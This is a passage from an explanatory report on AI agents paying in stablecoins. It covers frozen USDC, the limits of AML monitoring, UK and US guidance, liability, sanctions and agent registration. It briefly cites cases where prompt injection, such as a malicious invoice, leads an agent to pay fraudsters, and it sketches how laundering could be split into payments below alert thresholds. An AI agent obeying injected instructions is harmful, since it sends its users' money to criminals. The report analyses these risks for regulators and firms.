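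Freezing also has to happen quickly. Suppose an agent steals $100,000 in USDC, the victim reports it after 30 minutes, and the issuer freezes the coins the next day. The agent needs only seconds to exchange the USDC for ether, which no company can freeze. By the next day, the stolen USDC might belong to somebody who bought it without knowing it was stolen.

Criminals can also switch coins before a freeze. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that lost access to more than $29 million when an issuer froze one of its wallets. The group then launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. An agent could hold such a coin, but nearly all x402 sellers want USDC, so it would have to exchange the coin before buying from them.

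FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that stablecoins made up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transaction volume in 2025. Its recommendations include identity checks when somebody redeems stablecoins for ordinary money, according to CoinGeek. Such a check can catch a holder the issuer has never dealt with, but only if the holder redeems the coins instead of spending them.

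### One large payment or a million small ones

Monitoring software often raises an alert when a payment is unusually large or an account makes unusually many payments. Hodge points out that agents' payments are smaller than nearly every value limit and more numerous than nearly every count limit. Both kinds of rule therefore work badly for agents, as a comparison of two ways to move $10,000 shows.

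| | One $10,000 transfer | A million one-cent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for any payment above $3,000 | Yes | No |
| Alert for more than 50 payments in a day | No | Yes, even if spread over months |
| Time to review each payment for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | About four years of full-time work |
| Fee at Coinbase's price per settlement | A tenth of a cent | About $1,000 |

Adjusting the limits doesn't solve the problem, because a value limit of half a cent would flag every purchase and a count limit of a million would flag almost nobody.

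The count rule also flags honest customers. Suppose 1,000 customers have agents that each buy 5,000 web pages a day, and one is laundering money. The rule flags all 1,000. If staff spend 20 minutes on each, finding the launderer could take up to 333 hours.

A launderer, though, has little reason to pay one cent at a time. Moving $1 million this way would take 100 million payments, about half of all the x402 payments Hodge counted over roughly 16 months, and would cost about $100,000 in fees. Payments of $900 would still fall below $3,000 each, and moving the same sum would take 1,112 of them and cost about a dollar in fees. Hundreds of medium-sized payments are therefore a more likely laundering pattern than millions of tiny ones. Investigators know this pattern well, and deliberately splitting transactions to avoid a reporting requirement is a crime in the United States.

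KPMG's *Your money, their agent* suggests warning signs that suit agents better than a simple limit. They include many transfers just under a threshold, money that circulates between agents, and unusual payments soon after an agent has read an untrusted web page. The last sign could help catch prompt injection, but only a company that can see what the agent reads could use it.

Money circulating between linked wallets is a less reliable warning sign. Most x402 settlements on Base were between such wallets, perhaps often for harmless bookkeeping, so an alert based on these links could produce many false alarms.

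Monitoring totals would help. Software could group linked wallets and add up what each group pays each recipient, so that a million one-cent payments appeared as a single $10,000 entry. But with x402's batch payments, the blockchain may show only one large transfer, so investigators need the seller's records to see the individual purchases.

### Guidance that names AI agents

In November 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published guidance specifically on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA asks financial firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from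 an agent or from a wallet that an agent controls.

The guidance doesn't ban such payments or require firms to accept them. Under it, a company can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider. If its agent carries out a regulated activity, such as a payment service, the company may need authorisation. A regulated firm also remains responsible for an AI system it buys from someone else.

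The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The public mostly hears about dramatic failures and rarely about payments that a bank stopped in time, so these reports could help fill a gap in the evidence.

American financial firms have to rely mainly on existing rules. KPMG finds no exemption for agents in the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. An October 2026 FinCEN alert with "Foreign-Agent-Directed Transactions" in its title appears to concern foreign middlemen who tell American money services businesses whom to pay, not AI agents. FATF's July 2026 update mentions AI agents as tools that criminals may use to find flaws in smart contracts.

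Some older rules assume that a person is present. British payment law generally requires customers to provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint, which an agent does not have. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that the customer could prove their identity once and let the agent use a substitute credential afterwards. The government has decided to remove these requirements from legislation so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write more flexible ones.

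### Who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster

Software isn't a legal person, so under US law a user, developer, platform operator or other recognised party must be responsible for an agent's payment, according to a Gamma Law analysis cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Which party is responsible often depends on how the agent paid.

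Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes American law on such payments as largely settled between customers and their banks. If a consumer gives an agent the credentials for a bank account, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even when the agent exceeds its instructions. The consumer generally bears the loss unless they had told the bank that the agent no longer had permission, or the bank broke its own security procedures.

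An agent's credit card purchase probably counts as authorised too, but the consumer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrive, and the merchant usually bears that loss. For business transfers, the bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the transfer generally binds the customer.

The law is much less clear about disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent. Suppose a user sets a $500 limit and the agent books a $900 flight. The bank can rely on the credentials it received, so the user has to seek the extra $400 from the agent's provider or the airline. Visa requires providers to enforce the user's limits and keep records of the instructions. Those records could support the user's claim, but Visa's rules don't determine whether it succeeds. A provider's contract may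 put the loss on the user, as Stripe's terms do for purchases through Stripe Projects.

In the UK, it is also unclear whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. RUSI gives the example of a small business whose agent makes a payment because of a prompt injection in an invoice. British law offers the business two possible ways to recover its money.

The first covers payments that the customer didn't authorise, which the bank must refund. A customer can consent in advance rather than approve each payment, so the bank could argue that the business authorised this one when it set up the agent. The business would have a stronger case if it had allowed the agent to pay only existing suppliers, using bank details the business had already verified, and a weaker one if it had let the agent choose recipients freely.

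The second is a scheme that began in October 2024 and covers consumers, charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into authorising a bank transfer. However, it defines a scam as the use of dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only the software. RUSI argues that such a payment could fall outside both sets of rules. A court might instead decide that deceiving a business's agent amounts to deceiving the business, but this isn't written in the rules.

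The scheme wouldn't help if the agent had paid in stablecoin. The UK Treasury has proposed bringing some stablecoins under payment rules, but those issued abroad would stay outside unless the UK recognised the foreign country's regulation as similar to its own. A British user who pays in USDC could therefore still lack these protections after the reform.

### Should the user, the developer or the bank pay?

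There are reasonable arguments for each. The user chooses the agent, sets its limits and benefits from its work. The developer can fix a weakness once for every customer, whereas a small business can't easily tell whether its agent will resist prompt injection. The bank can't see the malicious invoice, but it may notice that many customers have started paying the same new account.

In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, called the present allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The banks have an interest in clearer rules, which could move some losses to technology companies.

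Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests that regulators could ask whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits, and whether the particular payment stayed within them. If it didn't, the company that deployed the agent might take some of the responsibility.

This would work better for mistakes than for fraud. Suppose a user gives an agent £100 a month for groceries. If it spends £80 on a computer game, it has broken its instructions. If it pays £80 to a convincing fake grocer, the payment may satisfy both tests even though the user gets nothing. Regulators would still need a separate rule for fraud. Pinsent Masons expects them to consider making the developer responsible when the fraud exploited a weakness in the agent's own software.

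Requiring banks to cover every such loss would protect users, but it would also give banks a strong reason to block agents, as some already do. If users bore every loss instead, developers would have less reason to improve security.

### Who answers for a breach of sanctions

Sanctions law is stricter than fraud law in one respect. In the United States, a company can face a civil penalty for paying a sanctioned party even if it didn't know it was doing so, though a criminal conviction requires proof that it broke the law wilfully.

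If a company's agent picks a sanctioned business because it is the cheapest, the company can't escape a civil penalty by pointing out that software made the choice. It can ask for a lower penalty if it had a serious system for preventing breaches, such as a program that checked each recipient against the sanctions list before the wallet signed the payment. Telling the model to obey the law would be weaker evidence of such a system, because nothing forces the model to comply.

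Payment companies have their own sanctions duties. Coinbase's facilitator already declines payments that involve sanctioned addresses. Under the rules proposed in April, stablecoin issuers would also have to maintain a sanctions compliance programme. Morrison Foerster notes that this would be the first such requirement for a specific category of Americans or American companies. But address lists include only the wallets that authorities or analysts have identified, so a sanctioned business can pass the check by using a new wallet.

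The developer's position is less certain. A company that runs the agent and controls the customer's money is much more directly involved in the breach than a programmer who published free code. Wu argues that existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but that agents from anonymous developers on decentralised infrastructure are still an unsolved problem.

Courts still need to decide several of these questions, including whether a user's consent covers a payment that an agent made on a fraudster's instructions, how far a provider can shift losses through its contract, and when a developer who doesn't control the agent shares responsibility for what it does.

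### Would it help to register agents?

Banks and regulators increasingly talk about "know your agent" checks, similar to "know your customer" (KYC) checks. KPMG recommends that a financial firm record who built and operates each agent, which tools it uses, what it is allowed to do and how to shut it down. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Sheldon Mills's review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority called for arrangements that link each agent to the person who authorised it and the powers that person gave it. The Treasury plans a "trust framework" that would include such checks, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026).

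These checks would help most when the operator is honest or careless. If an agent sent the same payment 500 times, the recipient could find its operator quickly. A shop could confirm that an agent had permission to spend £200 before accepting the order. If an agent broke the law without being told to, investigators would have a name to start from.

Registering agents would do less to prevent deliberate crime. A criminal can register with a stolen identity or pay somebody else to register. An attacker can also use prompt injection to make a registered agent send a fraudulent payment, and the registration would make that payment look more trustworthy.

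Better identity documents could make false registration harder. In September 2026 American regulators confirmed that banks may accept government-issued digital credentials, such as mobile driving licences, when identifying customers. Mondaq's *Regulators Clear Path For Verifiable Digital Credentials In Customer Identification* explains that a bank can check the issuing authority's digital signature, and that this protects much better than looking at a picture of a document. The guidance covers people opening bank accounts, but a registry of agents could use the same credentials.

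Voluntary registration has attracted few users so far, and Hodge points out that nobody verifies the ownership claims in public registries such as ERC-8004's. Incentives probably explain much of the low uptake. An x402 seller gets paid whether or not the buyer has registered, so it has little reason to ask about registration. Until sellers do, honest operators gain little by registering, and dishonest ones have strong reasons to avoid it.

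Registration also reduces privacy, and does so more on a public blockchain than at a bank. Once somebody links a wallet to a name, anyone can read its past and future payments. If a law firm's agent bought dozens of reports from a company that specialises in one industry, a competitor might guess that a client was planning a takeover. A private register would reduce this risk. The registrar would know the operator's name, but a seller would learn only that an accountable person existed, and the police could ask for the name with a court order.

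The cost to lawful users depends on what they have to register. If each agent needed a $2 identity check, a company that started 1,000 sub-agents for a single job would pay $2,000. Checking the company once and letting it vouch for its sub-agents would be far cheaper. Even a single check could exclude hobbyists and people without suitable documents.

A compulsory scheme would also need a definition of an agent. Gong argues that agent finance includes even a simple script if it can move assets or buy services. That definition is easier to enforce than one that depends on whether the software contains a language model, because you can't tell that from a wallet address. But it would also cover a lot of ordinary automation, such as a script that buys a weather forecast every morning.
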